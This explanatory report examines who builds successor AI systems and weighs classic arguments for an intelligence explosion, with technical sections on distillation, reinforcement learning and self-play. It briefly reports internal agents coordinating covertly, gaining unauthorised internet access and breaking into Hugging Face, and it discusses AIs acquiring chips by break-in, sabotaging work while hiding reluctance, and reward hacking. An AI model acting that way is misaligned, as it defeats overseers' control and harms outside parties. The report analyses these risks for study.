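# Who Would Train an AI Smarter Than Today's Best? The Question Behind Arguments for Recursive Self-Improvement

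## What training a successor involves and who does it now

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. The loop is "full" when it needs no human contribution. Such a loop might produce an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. But the loop may never speed up much if it keeps running into harder problems, and progress could speed up a great deal while people still choose the research directions. Computer scientists discussed recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions decades before anyone could test the ideas. They became practical questions in the 2020s, when the companies that build the most capable AI systems began using those systems to help build the next ones.

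A successor is a new AI system that its makers intend to be more capable than the best one that exists when its training begins. Training one is a large industrial project. The common shorthand "AI builds better AI" leaves out who chose to start the project and whose chips it runs on.

### From budget to release

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Training means running the network on examples and adjusting the weights after its mistakes so that it does slightly better on later attempts. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest existing level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made broadly available. Developers disclose more about the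 last stages of building a model than about the first, so Astra's documents are informative mainly about the middle and later stages.

The project starts with a budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The budget limits how much compute (computing hardware and its running time) the developer can use, which roughly limits how large the network can be and how much data it can train on.

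Researchers try ideas on small models before spending that sum on a new design. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A change that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so part of a researcher's skill is guessing which changes will carry over.

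Meanwhile, other staff assemble the training material. They collect text, images and other data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. They increasingly use synthetic data generated by existing models or simulations. For later stages, they need training environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score each attempt, such as a programming problem and tests that the code must pass.

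In pretraining, the network learns general patterns and a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples. For text, it does this mostly by predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but does not yet reliably do what a user asks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. The "self" in self-improvement can therefore mislead, because OpenAI made a new model rather than having an older one rewrite its own weights, though earlier models may well have contributed code or data.

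Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. The score may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match those its builder intends, happens at this stage. Alignment work can also begin earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes alignment improvements that start with the composition of the pretraining data.

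Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the test results satisfy them. The tests cover what the model can do, how much harm it could cause and whether it stays within the limits its makers set. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model. After testing, developers use the model internally and then decide whether to release it.

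After training a model, a developer must separately decide whether to release it. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was holding Astra back in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI then concluded that Astra did reach that level, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers got it over the following days.

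### Five roles

Those stages divide the work by time, but sorting it by kind of contribution better shows who builds a successor. This report uses five roles: deciding, researching, supplying compute, running the training, and checking the result. These roles are not an industry standard, and one engineer may fill several of them in a day.

Company leaders and senior researchers commit the budget, approve the design, and choose whether to continue training, stop it or release the model. Models can inform these choices, but people have the authority to make them.

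People and AI systems now share the research, and AI already writes most of the code at some frontier developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research in the narrow sense (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Anthropic reports that in engineering, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that in research, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person or better. People keep an advantage in research taste, the judgement of which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic is describing its own product, but its admission that a large gap in judgement remains is easier to believe because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

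The developer supplies the compute, from its own data centres or from providers that rent it out. Someone within the company divides the chips between training, experiments and serving customers. AI systems contribute less to this role than to the other four, and definitions of recursive self-improvement tend to omit this. Anthropic describes the end point as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, "given enough compute", which leaves supplying the compute to someone else.

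Engineers run the training, with growing help from AI agents (AI systems that can act through software tools). A large run needs constant monitoring for signs of failure, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe this work as relying on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. OpenAI's researchers have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex, according to a company statement quoted in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and Claude traced the fault to an obscure setting and confirmed a fix.

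Checking involves the widest range of participants. Staff write evaluations and read the results, other models grade outputs and review code, and outside organisations sometimes test the finished model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026, it judged that the model was still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests, and its findings were consistent with that judgment.

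### Three possible builders

Writers who speak of AI building AI may have different builders in mind. The builder may be an AI that makes a successor to serve its own goals. It may be a company that wants a successor and has AI systems do most of the work. In the most modest version, it is a group of people who use AI as a tool and do most of the thinking themselves. Who fills the five roles depends on which builder is meant.

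| Role | An AI acting for its own ends | A developer using AI labour | People using AI as a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | The AI | Company leaders | Company leaders |
| Researching | The AI and any copies or helpers it can run | Mostly AI systems, within directions that people set | People, who hand over single tasks |
| Supplying compute | Nobody, unless the AI can obtain chips | The company | The company |
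| Running the training | The AI | AI agents, with access that the company grants | Engineers, with AI help |
| Checking the result | The AI, by its own standard | People and AI graders, by the company's standard | People, with automated tests |

Using AI as a tool and using it as a workforce differ in degree. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a range from using AI to generate hypotheses to deploying teams of artificial researchers for every step. Frontier developers in 2026 are somewhere in that range and moving towards the fully automated end. An AI acting for its own ends is not simply the next point on the range, because a company could automate all of its research and still be the builder. The purpose, the chips and the final decisions would still be the company's.

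If an agent at a frontier developer designs a much better model, someone still has to supply the chips to train it. When a researcher is using the agent as a tool, nothing more happens until the researcher acts on the design. An agent that belongs to an automated research team may go straight on to test the design, using chips the company has set aside for experiments. It still cannot start the full training run, which would take tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The company has assigned those chips to other work, and someone with authority would have to reassign them. An agent acting for its own ends would also lack the chips it needed. It would have to win over whoever controls them, pay for others elsewhere, or break in.

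Developers can put such limits in writing. Charnock and colleagues give access to chip clusters and changes to a model's own weights as examples of uses that a developer might prohibit for its internal models. Such a prohibition works only as well as the software and supervision that enforce it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another, but agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is good evidence that permissions can fail, but weaker evidence that an agent could get a successor trained, because a frontier training run requires sustained use of a large cluster and a break-in does not.

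### The frontier outsiders do not see

The AI system that helps build a successor may be one the public has never used. Developers commonly use a model internally before releasing it, and Pistillo points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that they may also never release it. The practice is not new. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before releasing GPT-4, but models can now do more while they await release.

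Anthropic's models of 2026 show both patterns. In March a data leak revealed that the company was testing a model more capable than any it had released, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. Anthropic used this model, Claude Mythos Preview, heavily for coding and data generation while only certain customers had access, according to its own risk assessment. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than its best released model, Mythos 5. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release".

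It is debatable how far ahead Model 2 was. Anthropic called it a noticeable improvement for internal work, but a smaller step than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz inferred from that comparison that the model might be several releases ahead for internal purposes, though he noted that it scored only slightly higher on a general capability index. He saw several good reasons to withhold it. Anthropic might have specialised it for in-house tasks, or might worry about causing harm or helping competitors speed up.

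Many researchers expect such gaps to persist. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that a company would keep its largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on that model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The sample is small, but the researchers' commercial reasoning is easy to follow, since a model that speeds up research is worth more to its owner while rivals lack it.

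An internal model can also differ from a public one in what the company lets it do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and research systems that can run code on company servers or change production systems, access that a customer's chatbot doesn't have. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore differ in how much of a successor's development those models can carry out.

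Outsiders occasionally get access to companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. Otherwise, the public learns about these models when a company chooses to describe them or when something leaks, so it is hard to know how far released products lag behind the frontier.

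### Software progress and hardware progress

AI systems can help build a successor by improving software or hardware. Software, as Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term, covers the data, algorithms, code and working processes of AI research, including methods that get more out of the chips a company already has. Hardware progress means better chips or more of them, and AI can help with that too, for instance with chip design.

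Software progress feeds back into AI research faster than hardware progress. A developer that uses a better training method to make a better model can use that model for research almost at once, and this loop could run inside a single company on the chips it already has. A better chip design has to go through manufacturing and construction cycles that usually last years. The hardware loop also involves many more parties, including chip makers, data-centre builders and electricity suppliers, and any of them can delay it.

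For this reason, much of the current argument concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, one that comes from better algorithms, data and methods without more chips. Training would still slow this process, because a frontier run can take three months or more, however quickly human or AI researchers come up with new ideas. A developer can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training, but Chan, Winter and colleagues think it is unclear how far that can go.

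## The classic argument and the builder it assumes

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) argued that machines would design ever better machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

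Good argues from what the machine could do to what would happen. That step requires the machine to want to design a better machine, and someone to turn the design into a working one. His argument covers only researching, one of the five roles in making a successor.

He did consider the cost of the first machine. He estimated that simulating the neurons of a human brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 a neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise before the machine existed. In the meantime, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working closely together, with people supplying the imagination and computers the fast, accurate calculation. He hoped the results would attract large grants by about 1980. He gave no budget for later machines, and wrote only that ultraintelligent machines would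 design them all.

Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to be put out of work. He replied that such a machine could still gradually improve itself "out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". This removes its reason to refuse, since it no longer has to build its own replacement. But Good did not explain where it would get the equipment.

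### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the argument out in steps so that critics can see what they have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

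He offers two arguments that AI will arrive, and in both the builders are human. The first is that if the brain is a machine, people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce intelligent behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

The builders are still human in the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers expects people to reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Nor is brain simulation on its own, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning probably is, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. On this account, people could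 build a system with greater than human intelligence without any AI helping to design it.

The machine becomes the builder only in the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, "human or artificial", AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. It then creates AI₂, which exceeds AI₁ by at least the same margin, and so on. For this to continue, each gain in intelligence must bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

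Small changes to this assumption make a large difference. Suppose that AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, and that each system is 10% more intelligent than its creator. The line reaches AI++ after 49 generations, since 1.1 to the 49th power is just over 100. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the line never gets more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Chalmers himself raises this pattern as a possible failure. Even in the successful case, 49 training runs of three months each would take about twelve years, which fits Chalmers's "within decades" better than an overnight explosion. Faster chips or larger steps would shorten that time.

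Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure across humans and machines, so Chalmers restates the argument for any ability G, such as programming. If people can build a system with more G than they have, and every later gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the G that a system can build into its successor, then G explodes. Whether other traits also explode depends on how closely they rise with G. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely to do so than happiness.

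### Having the means and wanting to

Chalmers distinguishes more explicitly than Good between what someone could do and what they would do. He works on the assumption that someone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Defeaters, the things that could prevent this, are therefore either situational or motivational.

Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature stop when they run out of something, usually energy. He expects energy to last for many generations of AI+, and thinks much the same about money. His reply is about the total supply, but an AI can lack chips even when they are plentiful if other people own them. Chalmers admits that a resource shortage could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the capacity.

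Motivational defeaters include decisions not to build AI+ and government bans on building it. Another is an AI+ being disinclined to create a successor, either because its designers made it that way or because it is intelligent enough to see that a successor is not in its interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion. A defender of the argument can answer that an explosion needs only one AI+ that greatly values creating something more intelligent. Chalmers accepts this if that AI+ comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to stop it.

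### The same argument with other builders

Since people are the builders up to AI+, only the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on who builds next.

If the builder is an AI acting for its own ends, the proportionality thesis is too weak to support the argument, because it covers only design ability. An AI that is 10% better at design is not necessarily 10% better at obtaining a data centre. The AI's motives also matter in every generation, because if the twentieth system in a line of 49 declines to build its successor, the line ends there unless someone else builds it.

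A developer that uses AI labour supplies both the motive and the chips. The company can retrain a reluctant model or give the work to another one, so the AI's own wishes matter much less, unless it hides its reluctance and sabotages the work. The company's wishes matter instead, and competition strengthens them. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might block AI+ because of its dangers, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. But the proportionality thesis must now hold for the company as a whole, including its fixed stock of chips and the managers who approve training runs. Better AI researchers might raise the company's output by much less than their own improvement.

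Chalmers's induction requires each creator to be more intelligent than the last. It doesn't work as written when people use AI as a tool, because human researchers stay about as intelligent as they were. The combination of person and tool can improve, though, and Chalmers allows a sufficiently enhanced human mind, including one extended by outside technology, to count as AI+. He expects such hybrids to be only a first stage, because biological thinking is slow and brain architecture may limit it. The loop between people and their tools could still accelerate progress, but the people would limit its pace.

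Of the three possible builders, the developer fits Good's conclusion most easily, because this case requires no assumption about what a machine wants and most of the thinking can still speed up.

### Easy and hard self-improvement

Good described two processes. In his main argument, a machine designs other machines, while the machine that fears for its job changes itself. In 2026, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, named the two processes. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* describes the "easy" kind as AIs replacing human researchers and developing other, better AIs. In the "hard" kind, an AI changes its own design, not just the values of its weights. The result has exactly the same memories and goals but, for instance, needs less data or compute.

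One reader asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The answer in the comments was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy self-improvement, while it would be hard for GPT-5 to turn itself into something else without losing any of the information in its weights.

The old system and its successor are the same thing only in the hard case. The improved system keeps the old one's knowledge and goals, so the old system loses nothing by making the change. In the easy case, the new model gets its abilities and goals from its own training, and the old model may have no more in common with it than an engineer has with a product. GPT-6 Astra is an example of the easy case, since OpenAI trained it as a new model.

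The post suggests that hard self-improvement may be impossible for neural networks. A network's weights encode what it has learned only in combination with its architecture, so replacing the architecture tends to scramble that knowledge. If hard self-improvement is impossible, present-day AI cannot use Good's answer to the reluctant machine. It could only train another model and hope that the new model shared its goals.

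There may be intermediate cases. One commenter suggests adding new parameters to a network that leave its behavior unchanged at first, then training the network to use them. This training makes the network more capable and may also change its goals.

The post also claims that hard self-improvement carries no danger of misalignment, because the AI creates no successor. That is true only because the definition requires the AI's goals to stay the same. An AI attempting it would still need some way to check that its goals hadn't changed. And if its developers had failed to give it the goals they intended, even a perfect rewrite would keep the unintended ones.

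### Hanson: progress comes from a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one system, or one team, could control enough of the process of improving AI to pull far ahead of everyone else. He debated this with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

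Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. He pointed out that tools have always helped make better tools, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually fade. By his count, at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

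The nearest real case Hanson knew was the team of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He was right about where computing was going and had a skilled team working on it for years, but the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools require "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

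Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which he called recursivity. He thought that this, and the way early wins make later wins easier, explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A better computer mouse does little to improve the mind of the person designing the next mouse, but a better AI researcher designs the next one itself. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why early wins would help AIs more than they help human teams with tools.

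Hanson's later writing describes the scenario he rejects more exactly. In its typical form, according to *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, an AI and its small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, discover one big improvement to the AI's architecture, and soon outgrow the rest of the world. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) gives this much less than a 1% chance because it combines too many unlikely assumptions. The method of improvement has to be far faster than any before it and keep working across many tasks and many orders of magnitude. Separately, the AI has to change from a tool that others control into an agent pursuing its own goals.

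Much of this is persuasive against a lone AI or a small team, but less so against a frontier developer, which is far larger. Two of the factors Hanson lists as keeping competitors level still apply to such a company, since it depends on suppliers who share in its gains, and rivals can copy ideas that leak out. But when a developer keeps its best model for internal use, as Anthropic did with Model 2, it does part of what UberTool planned. Hanson's argument also leaves room for an intelligence explosion spread across a whole industry. According to *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion in their in-person debate was whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a much larger share of their new world than those in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

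*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's reliance on economic history. Nobody would forecast the aftermath of a 100-megaton bomb by extending past growth trends, because we know enough about bombs to expect a result far outside those trends. Extrapolation is reliable only where reasoning about the mechanism gives roughly the same answer. The objection is fair, but it makes the classic argument depend again on its own mechanism, the proportionality thesis.

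### Thorstad: growth that does not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against that thesis. He is willing to grant that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and many accounts of an intelligence explosion describe even faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such claims need very strong evidence because rapid growth so often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model projected that the human population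 would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He points out that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when no one had yet made the easy discoveries. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

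Thorstad's positive case starts from the finding that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the fish near the surface first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. AI researchers would also face this growing difficulty.

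The chip example also supports a reply, because progress continued for more than forty years despite falling research productivity as the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad calls that unsustainable, and for human researchers it probably is. But a developer can copy AI researchers, and each better model adds to the research effort. Whether that effort grows faster than the problems get harder has to be measured. Even if returns eventually fall, Chalmers's argument needs them to hold up only for the number of generations it takes to reach AI++.

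Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. This point is weaker than it looks because, on the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had warned that whether growth looks explosive depends on the measure, and Thorstad can fairly answer that defenders of the classic argument should say which measure they mean.

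His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the remaining tenth does not speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies this to the parts of an algorithm, and to mining, factories and power supply. It also applies to people. Suppose that approving and checking take up a tenth of the time needed to make a successor, and that people do this work no faster than before. Even if AI did everything else instantly, successors would arrive only ten times as often. That is far short of the runaway growth Thorstad argues against, but if each successor were as large a step as before, it would still fit five years of progress into six months. To go much faster, the developer would have to give the approving and checking to AI as well.

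## Where extra ability comes from when no smarter teacher exists

Chalmers's argument requires each system to create one more capable than itself, but it does not explain where the new ability comes from. The makers of a successor cannot have it copy a better system, as a student might copy a better teacher, because no better system exists yet.

### Distillation

Where a better model exists, distillation (training a weaker model on its outputs) works very well. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, its model that reasons at length before it answers, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). One of these smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement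 learning solved only 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

Distillation helps explain how small, cheap models stay close behind the best ones, but it can't explain how the best ones improve, because somebody had to train R1 before anyone could distill it.

### Larger pretraining runs

In pretraining, the teachers are the millions of people who wrote the text. A model can outdo them partly by combining what they know, since no single author has read more than a small fraction of it. Predicting text can also take more ability than writing it. An author reporting an experiment's result only has to copy it from a notebook, while a model predicting that result does best if it can work out what would happen.

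A larger training run can produce a more capable model without a smarter teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a family of OpenAI models that shared a general design and a pretraining dataset but varied in pretraining compute by a factor of about ten million. The large models could do much better than the small ones on language tasks and chess puzzles.

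### Learning from attempts that succeed

When a computer can check the answers, a model can produce its own training material. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several kinds of automatic check, including correct answers, passed software tests, valid proofs and simulator scores. The checker can be much simpler than the model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, it reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the known answer.

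Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a set, and its attempts are independent. The chance that eight attempts at a problem all fail is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%, so the model solves about 83% of the problems at least once. On 1,000 problems, its 8,000 attempts include about 1,600 correct solutions. The developer discards the failures and trains the model on the successes, which makes similar solutions more likely next time. The improved model can then try harder problems that the old one would rarely have solved. Nobody has to be better at the problems than the model, but someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the solutions.

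DeepSeek used this kind of selection in one stage of R1's training. It also used a method that learns from failures by comparing each attempt with the others on the same problem. The method subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If successes score 1, failures score 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

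DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, directly from a base model, without showing it solutions written by people. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

### When attempts fail together

The 83% figure holds only if the attempts are independent. A model that always solves the same 200 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the others also averages 20% per attempt, but it still solves only those 200 when given eight attempts. It also learns nothing from comparing attempts, because all eight attempts at any problem get the same score and the formula gives each of them zero.

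Real models fall in between. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a small base model 120 AIME problems, and 10% of its attempts succeeded. With sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 30% of the problems. It would have solved about 81% if the attempts had been independent.

A successor most needs to learn from the problems on which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Across five models, standard reinforcement learning lowered this share by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Adding a few teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of each model's ability before the reinforcement learning raised the share by 9.8 points over the base models. However, this method relies on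 a teacher that the makers of a successor do not have.

Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Zhang and colleagues found support for this in an experiment where reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate in mathematics from 10% to 19%. Replacing the base model's choice of word or word fragment with the trained model's at only 4% of positions recovered about 90% of that gain. Forcing the base model to begin each answer with "Alright" recovered 35%. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from one word, so at least that part of the gain came from ability it already had.

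Such gains still matter. A model that gets each step of a twenty-step task right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. Greater reliability on short problems can therefore let a model complete long ones, and it can then learn from those successes. Both studies also used models far smaller than frontier models, and Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve.

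### When the checker is wrong

A faulty checker does more damage as the problems get harder. Suppose it accepts 5% of wrong answers. In the example with a 20% success rate, 8,000 attempts produce 1,600 right answers and 6,400 wrong ones, and the checker accepts 320 of the wrong ones. One in six accepted solutions is then wrong, but training may well still work. On problems where only 1% of attempts succeed, the same checker accepts 80 right answers and 396 wrong ones. Five in six accepted solutions are then wrong, so the checker may be useless on the harder problems that a successor would need in order to learn something new.

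Training strengthens whatever the checker accepts, so the model gets better at making the particular mistakes that the checker misses, a problem researchers call reward hacking. To avoid it, DeepSeek graded R1-Zero with fixed rules instead of neural networks, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). For R1, it added graders based on human preferences only in the last stage, after training the model's reasoning.

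### Self-play

In a game like Go, self-play avoids the problem of every attempt failing. A program that plays against itself always faces an equally strong opponent, and every game has a winner it can learn from.

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go this way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the loop. For any position, a neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. A search then uses the network to simulate 1,600 ways play might continue, and it usually finds a stronger move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess is closer to the search's choice and its estimate is closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the loop repeats.

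AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

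A larger version trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185 with search. Without search, playing its first guess each time, it was rated 3,055. That gap means the version with search would be favored by about 200,000 to one, so most of its strength came from searching. But training had also enabled it to do in a single quick pass much of what used to take a long calculation. Its first guesses alone were nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, rated 3,144, which did search and had beaten the European champion.

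### Turning slow thinking into quick answers

AlphaGo Zero learned from a slower version of itself, which played better only because it spent longer on each move. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) proposed a similar training loop for the board game Hex, calling the slow search the "expert" and the fast network the "apprentice".

Language models can also give better answers when given more time. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 71.0% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of many answers to each question. A developer could train a model to give the majority's answer on the first attempt, even on questions with no answer key. Correlated errors are a danger here as well, because if most attempts make the same mistake, training will reinforce it.

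Many important questions have neither a final score nor one short answer that attempts could agree on. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that neither a program nor a person can judge directly. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines their answers. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly. Once the model has improved, its copies can answer harder subquestions, which lets the person and the copies answer harder questions together. The model then trains to match those answers too.

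At first the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Later the person mostly coordinates copies of the model. The person's judgement also takes the place of a checker, because the person decides how to weigh cost against service. The method relies on several copies and a coordinator doing better than one copy alone, though Christiano and colleagues think even a 10% advantage would be enough.

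They tested the method only on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, but needed about twice the computation per question. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable, but it doesn't show whether people can break real questions into useful parts. Errors can also build up because a combined answer is right only if several subanswers are right, so accuracy fell slightly at each level of difficulty.

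### Chollet's objection

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that no mind designs one greater than itself. He wrote that a single human brain is "not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). Billions of people have lived and none has done it. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI over a long period, but thought that AI would be no more able than a single person to design something greater than itself.

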